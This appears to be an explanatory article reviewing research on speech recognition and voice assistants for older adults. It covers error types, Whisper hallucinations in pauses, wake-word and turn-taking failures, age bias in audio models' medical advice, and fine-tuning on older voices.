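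A single figure for an age gap may also not show which group the system understands less well. Veliche and colleagues report a relative gap of 51.2% between age groups for Whisper large-v2 on Fair-speech, calculated by subtracting the lowest group's error rate from the highest and dividing by the highest. People aged 31–45 had the highest error rate, and the oldest group had the lowest.

Patel and colleagues recommend reporting each group's median error rate, its standard deviation, and its relative gap from the group with the fewest errors. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme results, but for older speakers those results may matter most. If a system understands 60 of 100 older people well and fails almost completely with the other 40, the median will look good. Publishing each speaker's age and error rate would reveal those failures and let readers choose their own comparison group.

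## What kinds of mistakes do recognisers make with older speakers?

Two people with the same error rate can have very different transcripts. One transcript may lack a few "um"s, while the other contains a sentence the speaker never said. For *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues recorded ten Dutch people aged 65 and over talking to a health chatbot, and ran eight recognisers on the 199 short recordings. The best, Whisper large-v3, had a word error rate of 6%, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and fillers such as "um". Some answers were transcribed much less accurately, and the table gives four of them in English translation.

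| What the person said | What the recogniser wrote | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's okay | Thank you for watching and until next time | Whisper large-v2 | 500% |
| Roughly as usual | I think that it is as it always is | Whisper large-v2 | 333% |
| Good afternoon | For the world | Whisper small | 300% |
| Again too complicated | Yes, it is very well | Whisper large-v3-turbo | 200% |

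The error rates don't reflect how harmful the mistakes are. "I think that it is as it always is" has an error rate of 333% but keeps most of the meaning. "Yes, it is very well" has the lowest error rate of the four, but it turns a complaint into good news in a conversation about the person's health.

Van Dijk and colleagues discuss ten of the 50 worst transcripts. They class five as mishearings, which resemble the speaker's words in sound or meaning, and five as hallucinations, which don't. All 50 came from the chatbot conversations and none from the comparison recordings of people aged 60 and over reading sentences aloud. The study had no younger group, so it can't show whether these mistakes become more common with age.

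### Wrong words, missing words and extra words

*Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova, 2019) classifies one recogniser's errors by type on two collections of recordings of people describing a picture. Speakers were 45 to 90 years old in DementiaBank and over 50 in the Healthy Aging collection. The recogniser was an older design, so current systems may make a different mix of errors.

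| Collection | Speakers | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DementiaBank | Healthy | 41.6% | 54.1% | 4.3% |
| DementiaBank | Alzheimer's disease | 39.1% | 57.0% | 3.9% |
| Healthy Aging | Healthy | 62.5% | 24.4% | 13.1% |
| Healthy Aging | Mild cognitive impairment | 63.4% | 21.8% | 14.8% |

These are shares of all errors, so they don't show which group had more errors. Within each collection, healthy and impaired speakers had nearly the same mix of error types. But the share of deletions in one collection was less than half that in the other. Recording quality may be the reason, since DementiaBank's recordings are decades old. No single pattern of errors seems typical of older speakers.

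The mix of errors also depends on how researchers count them. If someone says "summer's" and the recogniser writes "some of us", the standard method counts one substitution and two insertions. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) counts a single substitution, because all three words come from the same stretch of sound.

Substitutions usually happen when two words sound alike or the speaker pronounces a word unclearly. One recogniser in the Dutch study turned "goedemiddag" (good afternoon) into "groen de medaillon" (green the medallion). Insertions can happen when slow speech leads a recogniser to split one long sound into several.

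A quiet voice can cause deletions. In the tests reported in *WhisperD* (2025), Whisper produced no text for some low-volume speech by people with dementia. Other deletions are deliberate. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the six commercial services they tested removed fillers, and that Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. They also asked six people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, which style of transcript they preferred. All six chose the version without fillers, word fragments or repetitions.

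A program that looks for signs of dementia needs a fuller transcript. Balagopalan and colleagues added artificial errors to accurate transcripts and measured how well a program could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Deleting 40% of the words lowered its score by more than 10%. Substituting the same share lowered it by 6.3%, and inserting that many extra words lowered it by 2.8%. Deletions did the most damage because the program relied heavily on sentence structure, and the substituted and inserted words were common words that partly preserved that structure.

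### Voice commands from people with cognitive impairment

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) compared older people with and without dementia. The 83 participants read a fixed list of commands to an Amazon Alexa device over a video call. Cohn and colleagues then transcribed the recordings with the small and medium versions of Whisper, which can run on a laptop without sending private recordings elsewhere.

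| Group | People | Average age | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 30 | 70.9 | About 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72.2 | About 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 77.8 | 32% |

The people with dementia were about seven years older than the cognitively normal group, so age could have explained part of the difference. After Cohn and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, a gap of 14 percentage points remained. Age itself had no significant effect, although 83 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The difference between the cognitively normal and mildly impaired groups was not significant either.

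The larger model helped everyone, and people with dementia the most. If the published coefficients follow the usual coding, the adjusted gap was about 22 points with the small model and 6 with the medium one. Results from a small model may therefore exaggerate the problem users of a larger one would have.

The adjusted gap was also larger for commands that control devices, such as "Alexa, play jazz", at about 25 points, than for reminders, at about 5. Length may be part of the reason, since the device commands average 4.5 words, including "Alexa", and the reminders 7.9. A short command gives the recogniser little context, and one wrong word in "Alexa, pause" produces a 50% error rate.

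Cohn and colleagues also measured eight features of each recording: speaking rate with and without pauses, the share of silence, loudness, average pitch, variation in pitch, jitter and shimmer. Three of these predicted errors across both models, with higher error rates for recordings that were quieter, had more shimmer or had a smaller share of silence. People with dementia differed from the cognitively normal group on all three features.

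A change of one standard deviation in any of the three features went with a change of only 1 or 2 points in the error rate, so together they probably explain only part of the gap. Shimmer may not be a cause, since adding it artificially made no difference in Vipperla and colleagues' experiment. It may instead be more common in people who also articulate less clearly, but Cohn and colleagues didn't measure how clearly people articulated.

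The result for silence is surprising because people with dementia usually pause more. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the task explains it. Speakers needed to pause after "Alexa", and those with dementia may have run the name into the command. A pause after the name may help the recogniser.

The study probably understates the difficulty of everyday use. Reading from a script removed any trouble finding words, and the analysis left out four people with severe impairment.

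### How a pause can become a sentence

Pauses elsewhere can lead to invented text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the audio contains little or no speech, Whisper's decoder falls back on likely word sequences. It then writes something fluent, often a phrase that was common in its training data, such as "Thank you for watching", which probably comes from video captions.

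Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of background sound from an empty room. It wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. The rate was 97% for music and 89.9% for other sounds without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model produced text for only 40.3% of non-speech recordings. The results clearly depend on which sounds are used and whether punctuation alone counts as text.

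*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of invented text in transcripts of real speech. In April and again in May 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia. They looked for long passages that differed between the two transcripts, because invented text usually changed from one run to the next. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added different recipe steps after these words in each transcript.

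Confirmed hallucinations appeared in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a false statement about someone's health or a link to a website. The true rate of hallucination was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same in both runs.

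Pauses were one of the best predictors of hallucinations. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. In a model that included both, the share without speech was a significant predictor, but aphasia itself was not. According to the model's coefficient, going from 15% to 41% raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Age had no significant effect. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that "the very elderly" might also be affected, but they didn't test this separately.

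Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings produced hallucinations. Mei and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studied a larger group of people with aphasia using transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed 56 hallucinations, all from Whisper. Of these, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia, which is 1.2% of those recordings, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers. In 35 cases, the invented text was in a language other than English. The share of the recording without speech was again a strong predictor of hallucinations, but the evidence for an effect of age was weak.

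Counting insertions would not have revealed these hallucinations, because a repeated "the" and an invented diagnosis both count as insertions. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper's insertions equalled 5% of the words spoken. The rate was the same for Amazon, Microsoft and Rev AI, whose transcripts contained no confirmed hallucinations.

Silence doesn't always cause hallucinations. Mei and colleagues edited 241 recordings in seven ways and transcribed them again in February 2024. Across the original and edited versions, 7.8% of transcripts contained hallucinations. Loud noise throughout the recording and an early cut-off raised the rate significantly, but ten seconds of silence at the beginning did not. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that the position and length of added sounds affect the hallucination rate, which rises noticeably in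 recordings longer than 30 seconds.

Gaps in the middle of speech can greatly increase recognition errors. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. The average error rate of seven recognisers, counting every kind of error, rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for read English.

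Very short utterances cause similar problems. For English utterances of fewer than six words, the seven recognisers' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. One recogniser transcribed "yeah" as an apology for being unable to listen to audio files. Short clips contain little sound for a recogniser to use, and Tay and colleagues add that developers often remove them from training data.

Tay and colleagues didn't choose the speakers in these two tests by age, so applying the results to older people is an inference. The inference is reasonable because older people pause more often and for longer, and in the Dutch study "It's okay" was transcribed as "Thank you for watching". But natural pauses differ from bursts of noise, and neither Koenecke and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues found clear evidence that age itself raises the risk.

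Developers can reduce hallucinations by removing silence before transcription or by changing the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing hallucinations on non-speech sounds by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), another modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It repeated words in a loop on ten of them, which its developers fixed by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds.

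Training a recogniser too aggressively not to invent words can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on recordings without speech, so that it would learn to produce no text for them. It produced words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but recovered 41.1% of the phrases that were in a recording, compared with 69.8% without that training. Zolkepli then trained Whisper both on recordings without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tended to invent. The best model produced words for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. Testing such models on older people with weak voices would also be useful, because a model that too often produces no text might leave out what they say.

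### Drug names, numbers and "not"

Suppose an 80-year-old woman tells a health service, "I do not take warfarin now, I take five milligrams of apixaban." If the recogniser drops "not", the word error rate is only 8.3%, but the transcript shows her taking two blood thinners.

Four of her twelve words are critical: "not", "warfarin", "five" and "apixaban". If every word has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *k* critical words is:

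1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

Whisper large-v2's error rate in Dutch conversation was 19.6% for older speakers and 13.3% for teenagers. At those rates, the chance of getting at least one word wrong in a message with four critical words would be 58% for an older speaker and 43% for a teenager. The age gap would grow from 6.3 percentage points per word to about 15 per message.

Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower both figures, but unusual names are harder to recognise than common words, which would raise them. Sekkat and colleagues found, for example, that requests for particular music failed far more often than other requests. Long numbers are also error-prone. With an error rate of 2% per digit, 18% of ten-digit phone numbers would contain a mistake. Cohn and colleagues excluded the command to call a phone number from their analysis because it produced many errors for all speakers.

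Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well error rates reflect medical consequences. They used 298 wrongly transcribed patient utterances from calls after cataract surgery and mock appointments with a family doctor. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the patient's words and judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Most errors made no difference, and the word error rate was poor at predicting which ones did. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" is one substitution in five words, which gives the same error rate as replacing one word harmlessly.

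The clinicians initially agreed on 79% of the utterances and settled the rest by discussion. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and added some with high error rates, so the sample can't show how often dangerous mistakes happen in practice. They also didn't select patients by age. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that runs the cataract calls.

### Combining seven recognisers

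Different recognisers often make different mistakes, so combining recognisers can correct some of them. Woods, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in automated speech transcription during cognitive testing*, tried this with recordings of 453 people with an average age of 60.5. At home, participants retold two stories and described a picture, wearing headset microphones that reduced background noise.

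Woods and colleagues ran seven recognisers on the recordings and aligned the transcripts word by word. They converted each recogniser's confidence score for a word into an estimate of how likely the word was to be correct. At each position, they added up this evidence for each candidate word, and for there being no word, and chose the option with the most evidence. A word that one recogniser had wrongly inserted could therefore be left out if the others output nothing at that point.

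Individually, the seven recognisers had error rates from 3.68% to 47.67%. Combining them lowered the rate to 2.12%, which is 42% below that of the best single recogniser, or roughly 6,400 fewer errors in 412,741 words. Choosing a good recogniser made a much bigger difference than combining them, but the combination also produced more reliable confidence scores. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the best single recogniser. An assistant could use such a score to decide when to check a drug name with the speaker before acting on it.

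Woods and colleagues gave the recognisers lists of words from the stories and the picture, an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary conversation. Combining recognisers also can't correct a mistake that most of them make, and such shared mistakes may be common with the oldest speakers if all the systems learned from too few of them. Woods and colleagues report that the combination reduced differences in accuracy by race and gender, but give no results by age.

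## What goes wrong in the rest of the conversation?

Even a perfect transcript doesn't guarantee a useful reply. The steps before and after recognition may also work less well for older speakers, and some newer systems react to how the voice sounds. The evidence on these problems is more limited than the evidence on speech recognition. Some of the studies below have no younger group for comparison, and one tested almost nobody over 50.

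### Waking the device

A wake-word detector must decide from only a second or two of sound, with few surrounding words to help. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for the Spanish wake phrase "OK Aura". It has about 146,000 parameters and takes roughly 25 milliseconds per decision on a phone.

The recordings came from 546 people and totaled about four and a half hours. They included near misses such as "Hola Laura". The average age in the training and validation recordings was 37, and few of them came from people over 50.

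López and colleagues scored the detector with a measure called F1, which combines missed calls and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of wake phrases the detector caught, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table gives results for ordinary training and for a method called frequency masking.

| Age | Test speakers | Test clips | F1, ordinary training | F1, frequency masking |
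|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 11 | 135 | 0.9956 | 0.9880 |
| 31–40 | 11 | 138 | 0.9828 | 0.9828 |
| 41–50 | 24 | 295 | 0.9827 | 0.9847 |
| 51+ | 1 | 7 | Not scored | Not scored |

Only one of the 47 speakers in the test set was over 50. López and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 20 clips, so the age difference they report is between people in their twenties and people in their forties. They describe the result as a reason to pay attention to older adults, but it includes no data from anyone over 50.

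The difference is also small. With ordinary training, the scores of the youngest and oldest groups differ by 0.0129. If all the errors were missed calls, this would mean about one miss in 115 for the youngest group and nine in 265 for the oldest, people in their forties. A couple of unusual voices could account for that. A scarcity of training data can't explain the difference, because people in their forties were better represented in the data than people in their twenties.

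Frequency masking blanks out a random band of frequencies in some training clips, about a fifth of them in this case. This keeps the detector from relying too heavily on any one band, such as the one that carries the pitch of the voice. The method needs no information about speakers' ages, so it can be used with the many corpora that lack it.

López and colleagues report that masking cut the difference between the best and worst age groups by 83.65%, but their published scores show a cut of about 60%, from 0.0129 to 0.0052. Almost all of that cut came from a lower score for the youngest group. The lowest score of any group rose only from 0.9827 to 0.9828, so the detector's scores became more equal without noticeably improving for the people it had served worst.

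They also tried distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. The larger model was built on a network trained on 4.5 million hours of untranscribed speech. It reduced the difference between age groups by 85% compared with the ordinary detector, but it is too big to run constantly on a device. The small model reduced the difference by only 15%, and adding frequency masking didn't improve on that.

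In daily use, people also have to remember the wake word and say it in the right place. For *On Inclusion*, Cuadra, Baek and colleagues (2022) filmed 26 people with an average age of 73 trying out an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen. The participants were collecting or organising free groceries at two senior centres in a large US city. Nineteen had never used a voice assistant.

The researchers divided the footage into 221 short interactions. They judged 68 successful, 92 failed and 61 ambiguous. An interaction could be ambiguous because, for example, someone thanked the device and it didn't react. In 70% of the failures, the person had left out the wake word or mispronounced it. Some people said "Alexia", "Alexis" or "Alessa". Seven people put the name at the end of a request at least once, as one might with a person, and 13 started at least one interaction without the name.

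More recordings of older voices might help a detector accept "Alexia", but they wouldn't help someone who never says the name. Many participants also didn't notice the blue line that shows when Alexa is listening. One man talked about his retirement, his vitamins and his face mask, ended with "God bless!" and got no reply. Another participant got an answer about exercises for back pain, but got no response when they then asked about exercises for older adults without saying "Alexa" again.

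These problems may have more to do with inexperience than with age. Cuadra and colleagues had no younger comparison group, and they note that earlier researchers found many failed requests in the usage logs of people aged 18 to 64. The recordings also took place in public during the COVID-19 pandemic, so background noise and masks could have made detection harder.

### Pauses and interruptions

Once the device is awake, a pause can end a request too soon, as in the earlier pill reminder example. If the system ends a request after 800 milliseconds of silence, a 900-millisecond pause will cut the woman off, and the assistant may then ask her for the time while she is already giving it.

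Small differences in pausing can have a large effect. In a simple model where short pauses are more common than long ones, the chance that a pause lasts longer than a threshold *T* is:

e^(−*T*/*m*)

Here *m* is the speaker's average pause length. In this invented example, a younger speaker makes two pauses per request that average 250 milliseconds each, and an older speaker makes three that average 400 milliseconds each. The table gives the chance that the device cuts off a request at least once.

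| Silence that ends the turn | Younger speaker cut off | Older speaker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 25% | 64% |
| 800 ms | 8% | 35% |
| 1,500 ms | 0.5% | 7% |

The older speaker's average pause is only 150 milliseconds longer, yet at a threshold of 800 milliseconds the device interrupts her more than four times as often. A threshold that works well in tests with younger adults can therefore work poorly for her. Raising it to 1,500 milliseconds prevents most of the interruptions but makes everyone wait at least 1.5 seconds for every reply.

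Checking whether the words so far form a complete request doesn't always help, because the speaker may have more to say. In one of the filmed encounters, a woman asked, "Alexia what's the weather", took a deep breath and began to add "in Paris", but Alexa interrupted her with the local forecast. Her first four words were already a complete question, so checking the words alone would not have prevented the interruption.

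Polite introductions caused similar trouble. Another woman gave her name before asking about the temperature, which triggered Alexa's process for learning her voice and interrupted her request. She and two others ended up completing this voice training, and at the end all three repeated the phrase that starts it, apparently without understanding what the exercise was for.

Amazon's adaptive listening setting gives people longer to finish speaking. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Echo Dot speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. They turned on adaptive listening and a mode that accepts follow-up questions without the wake word. Participants still met frequent errors, mostly because Alexa misunderstood what they wanted. The study didn't compare homes with and without the settings, so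 it can't show how much they helped.

Both studies used versions of Alexa that predate Alexa+, and newer assistants may handle pauses better. A fair test would measure how often an assistant interrupts older and younger people making the same kinds of request, and how long each group waits for a reply. Counting interruptions alone would favour an assistant that is slow to reply.

### Talking to a machine as to a person

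Some older people phrase their requests in ways that designers may not expect. Much of the evidence comes from the MATCH corpus (Georgila, Wolters and colleagues, 2010). It contains the 447 healthcare booking conversations that Vipperla used to compare older and younger people's vocabularies. The participants were 26 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 aged 18 to 29.

In this Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants believed they were talking to an automatic system, but a hidden person chose its replies. This removed recognition errors, so any differences came from how people talked. Each participant tried nine versions of the system, which offered one, two or four options at a time and confirmed choices explicitly, implicitly or not at all.

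The designers expected that offering fewer options and asking for more confirmation would help people with limited working memory. Neither made bookings more successful. People finished faster when the system offered more options and didn't stop for explicit confirmation.

In *Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old*, Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009) sorted the participants by how they spoke, without using their ages. They counted things such as words, polite phrases and pieces of information that nobody had asked for, then used a statistical method to look for clusters. They found two, which they called "social" and "factual". The table gives averages per person over all nine calls.

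| Measure | Social group | Factual group |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 350 | 99 |
| Different words used | 99 | 30 |
| Uses of "please" | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| Expressions of thanks | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Times the person offered extra information | 15.3 | 1.6 |

Of the 41 people the method could clearly place, 12 were in the social group, and 11 of those were older. But 8 of the 19 older people were in the factual group and behaved almost exactly like the younger people there. The main difference was that they more often used phrases other than "yes" to agree, such as "that's fine".

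The 11-to-8 split slightly understates how many older participants were social, because Wolters and colleagues removed two older people with extreme results before sorting, and both were closer to the social group. Neither gender nor scores on tests of memory, reasoning and vocabulary predicted which group someone belonged to.

People in the factual group also adapted to the system. Their greetings, thanks and similar remarks fell from an average of 3.4 in their first three calls to 0.8 in their last three. In the social group the average went from 12.6 to 11.5, a change small enough to be due to chance. The system never responded to these remarks, so the social group had many chances to learn that the remarks made no difference.

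Wolters and colleagues conclude that a system should adapt to how a person behaves, not to the person's age. A system that treated all older people as chatty would have been wrong about 8 of the 19 older participants. But the sample was small and well educated, and the older participants averaged 66, so the split might be different among people over 80.

Extra words make a conversation longer even when the system understands them. In *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Bost and Moore found that polite wording was one of the main reasons the older participants' conversations were longer. Those participants also tended to be less satisfied.

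With a real recogniser, longer and more varied answers would also create more chances for error. Variants of "yes" and "no" made up 44% of younger people's words but only 21% of older people's. A system designed for "yes" can fail on "that would be lovely, thank you". One older participant accepted an offer to rebook by saying only "thank you", which a system might not recognise as an answer.

A shortage of data from older speakers also matters for reasons unrelated to their voices. Developers of the time often trained dialogue systems by having them talk to simulated users, programs that imitate real callers. Georgila and colleagues built some from the younger participants' conversations and others from the older participants'. In preliminary results, the simulations based on older people also covered younger people's behavior, but those based on younger people did not cover older people's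 behavior. Expressions of thanks were so rare in the younger group's data that a developer might have discarded them as noise.

Current language models handle polite or roundabout wording far better, so this problem has probably shrunk. In the second half of their study, Mahmood and colleagues added an Alexa function that passed questions to ChatGPT. They found that the function handled conversational speech well, although participants needed time to learn how to use it. If the device stops listening partway through a question, however, the language model still can't answer the rest.

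### What people do after a failure

When Alexa failed to respond, 12 of the 26 participants whom Cuadra and colleagues filmed leaned closer to it to get the exchange going again. A human observer would easily notice this signal, but the device didn't use it. The researchers suggest that leaning towards a device while looking at it could be another way to wake it, though this would require a camera that is always on.

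Alexa often didn't respond to soft, friendly voices. After repeated failures, the researchers encouraged people to speak up, and then to imagine they were angry with it. Several got an answer once they sounded upset. One woman replied in Spanish that she didn't speak so strongly, and she asked to stop after four failed attempts, having never woken the device.

Even when people placed the wake word correctly, only 48 of 88 interactions (55%) succeeded. Cuadra and colleagues also compared results by tone of voice, but some categories are too small to mean much. For instance, all three requests in an upset tone succeeded.

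Attempts to correct an error can also make things worse. Mahmood and colleagues attached a recorder to each Echo Dot to capture the whole of each exchange and the ten seconds after it. In the recordings, participants' corrections usually didn't address Alexa's original misunderstanding and led to further errors. This can be hard to see in usage logs alone, where earlier researchers had found entries such as "Unknown" in place of the person's words.

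An emergency leaves little time for repeated attempts. Young and colleagues analysed real calls to an emergency response service to improve HELPER, a system meant to detect falls and ask whether the person needs help. An early version understood only "yes" and "no", and its developers had tested it only with younger adults in simulated emergencies. Young and colleagues propose that the system pass the call to a person if it exceeds a time limit based on how long human operators need to decide what help to send.

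### Judgements made from the voice

Some systems use the sound of a voice as information, such as emotion recognisers, which estimate how someone feels from the way they speak. An emotion recogniser could misjudge older people if their voices differ from those it was trained on.

Borre and colleagues tested this with 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danish adults aged 55 to 82 (average 67). Each person said "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, twice in English and twice in Danish. The recogniser placed each recording on two scales, one from negative to positive and one from low to high energy. The researchers measured how far the result was from a target point for the intended emotion.

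None of the eight comparisons between the age groups was statistically significant. The largest difference was for sadness in Danish, where the average distance was 0.285 for teenagers and 0.372 for the older group. But with 12 people in each group and this much variation among them, a difference would have to be at least about 0.16, nearly twice the one observed, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore compatible with both no effect of age and a fairly large one.

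The recogniser also did poorly with both groups. In the pilot study, the targets for happiness, sadness and anger were each 0.5 from the neutral centre of the scales. If the main study kept those targets, a program that always output "neutral" would have had an average distance of 0.5 for each of these emotions. The recogniser's averages for happiness and anger were between 0.44 and 0.59, so it would have been hardly better than such a program for either age group. The participants were also acting, and one with acting experience did better than everyone else. Testing how well a system recognises older people's real emotions would require recordings of people who aren't acting.

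A misjudged voice could have more serious consequences in medicine. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) tested whether models that take in sound directly give different advice to patients who sound old. They used voice cloning to turn 170 written clinical cases into speech with the same wording. The older voices were cloned from six Common Voice contributors aged 60 and over, and there were ten young voices.

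Six models then decided whether each patient needed surgery. In one condition they answered directly, and in the other they first reasoned about the likely disease. The table shows the share of cases in which each model recommended surgery.

| Model | Direct: young voice | Direct: older voice | With reasoning: young voice | With reasoning: older voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 85.3% | 73.5% | 23.7% | 28.2% |
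| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87.6% | 90.1% | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

The largest difference was 11.8 percentage points, when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered directly and recommended surgery less often for older voices. When it reasoned first, it recommended surgery more often for them. DeSTA2.5-Audio's difference also changed direction with reasoning. In most other cases, the models recommended surgery less often for older voices. Tam and Chen found significant differences by age in four models with direct answers and in five with reasoning, but reasoning removed the significant differences between male and female voices.

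The models may have been reacting to something other than age itself. Recordings in the older voices averaged 42 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for the young voices. When Tam and Chen transcribed the recordings with Whisper, the word error rate was 8.9% for the older voices and 6.1% for the young ones. Small changes in wording clearly affected some models' answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when it received the original text but in only 14.8% when it received transcripts of the recordings, so some of its apparent age bias could come from misheard words.

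Six voices are also very few, so one odd-sounding clone could shift the older group's average. As in the Sonos study, the statistical test treated every answer as independent, although many came from the same voice. Tam and Chen kept only speakers whose age was obvious to listeners. In a sample of 200 Common Voice profiles, 18% had a stated age that didn't match how old the person sounded, so many real patients over 60 would give a model a weaker cue to their age.

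The experiment does show that these models' advice was unstable. Switching from text to speech changed the rate of surgery recommendations by up to 34.9 percentage points, about three times the largest difference between old and young voices. Recordings of equal length and clarity from many more older speakers would show how much of the remaining difference between old and young voices is due to age.

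### When people who give up leave no data

Failures can also affect later training data. If a company improves its assistant with recordings of people using it, people who stop using it because it misunderstands them no longer contribute recordings. The company then has fewer recordings of voices like theirs to train on, and the assistant may work even less well for similar speakers.

Suppose older people make up 10% of an assistant's users at first. Each month, 10% of the remaining older users stop using it, compared with 5% of the younger ones, and nobody new joins. After a year, 28% of the older users and 54% of the younger ones are left. Older people's share of users has fallen to 5.5%, and their share of new recordings will fall similarly if everyone speaks equally often.

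The company's figures could improve in the meantime. Suppose half of the older users start with a word error rate of 10% and the other half with 40%, for an average of 25%. If everyone in the second half stops using the assistant, the average for those who remain is 10%. The assistant would seem to have become much better at understanding older people, even though it hadn't changed.

Failed attempts to wake a device are particularly easy to miss, because the detector discards sound in which it doesn't find the wake phrase. The woman who gave up after four attempts would have left no request in Alexa's usage log. The home recorders that Mahmood and colleagues built also missed such failures, since they started only when Alexa's light came on. Cuadra and colleagues could count them because their camera ran continuously.

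Some evidence suggests that errors drive older people away. Georgila and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dulude in which 22 older visitors to a day centre were more likely to give up than 22 students. But only one of the study's six telephone systems used speech, and the others required people to press keys. In the filmed encounters, sessions with many early failures were much shorter because people didn't want to continue, and one woman said afterwards that she would never use a voice assistant.

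Older adults also stop using voice assistants for reasons that better recognition wouldn't necessarily fix. Cuadra and colleagues describe interviews with older adults who had abandoned them, many because they saw little use for them or found them awkward in a shared home. Some older users may leave more data than younger ones. Cuadra and colleagues cite an analysis of usage logs in which older adults used their assistant more. Someone who has to make the same request three times also produces three recordings, although the transcripts may be wrong.

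None of these studies measured the whole loop. Cuadra and colleagues observed single sessions and Mahmood and colleagues a single month, and neither group followed the recordings into a later version of the assistant. To measure the loop, a company would need to know its users' ages, record how often the assistant failed each user, including failed attempts to wake it, and track who stopped using it. It would then have to train one version on the recordings it had collected and another on recordings that restored the missing users' share. Finally, it would have to compare the two versions on older speakers whose recordings were not used to train either.

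## Does training on older speakers close the gap?

If a shortage of older voices causes recognition errors, adding older voices to the training data should reduce them. Researchers have tried this in at least seven languages, and error rates for older speakers usually fell, by 3% to 68% of the starting rate. But a lower error rate doesn't prove that a shortage of older voices caused the errors, and it doesn't always narrow the gap between older speakers and everyone else.

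### Three experiments in English and Dutch

Anderson, Liberman and colleagues (1999), in *Recognition of elderly speech and voice-driven document retrieval*, collected 78 hours of speech from 297 people with an average age of 79. A recogniser trained on older people's speech had a word error rate of 42.1%, versus 54.6% for one trained on other speakers.

In *Refining Automatic Speech Recognition System for Older Adults*, Chen and Asgari (2020) used recordings from I-CONECT, a project in which socially isolated people over 80 chatted online with a moderator. Of the 61 people recorded, 29 had mild cognitive impairment. Chen and Asgari fine-tuned a recogniser, already trained on 8,000 hours of other speech, on 12.7 hours from 53 of the participants. Its error rate on speakers outside the training data fell from 39.4% to 26.8%. Changing the model's design cut the rate by up to another 1.6 percentage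 points.

The test set contained only four people and 34 minutes of speech, so one unusual speaker could have changed the result a lot. Chen and Asgari also removed utterances shorter than three seconds, which are often the hardest to recognise. The recogniser is older than Whisper, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In *The development of an automatic speech recognition model using interview data*, Hacking, Verbeek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on 34 hours of Dutch interviews about the quality of long-term care. The model had already been trained on the Dutch part of Common Voice, and fine-tuning lowered its error rate on the interviews from 37.6% to 24.3%, or about 13 points. The paper also reports a larger drop, from 48.3% to 24.3%, but the 48.3% comes from a different model, trained on the Spoken Dutch Corpus. About 11 points of that drop came from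 choosing a different general corpus.

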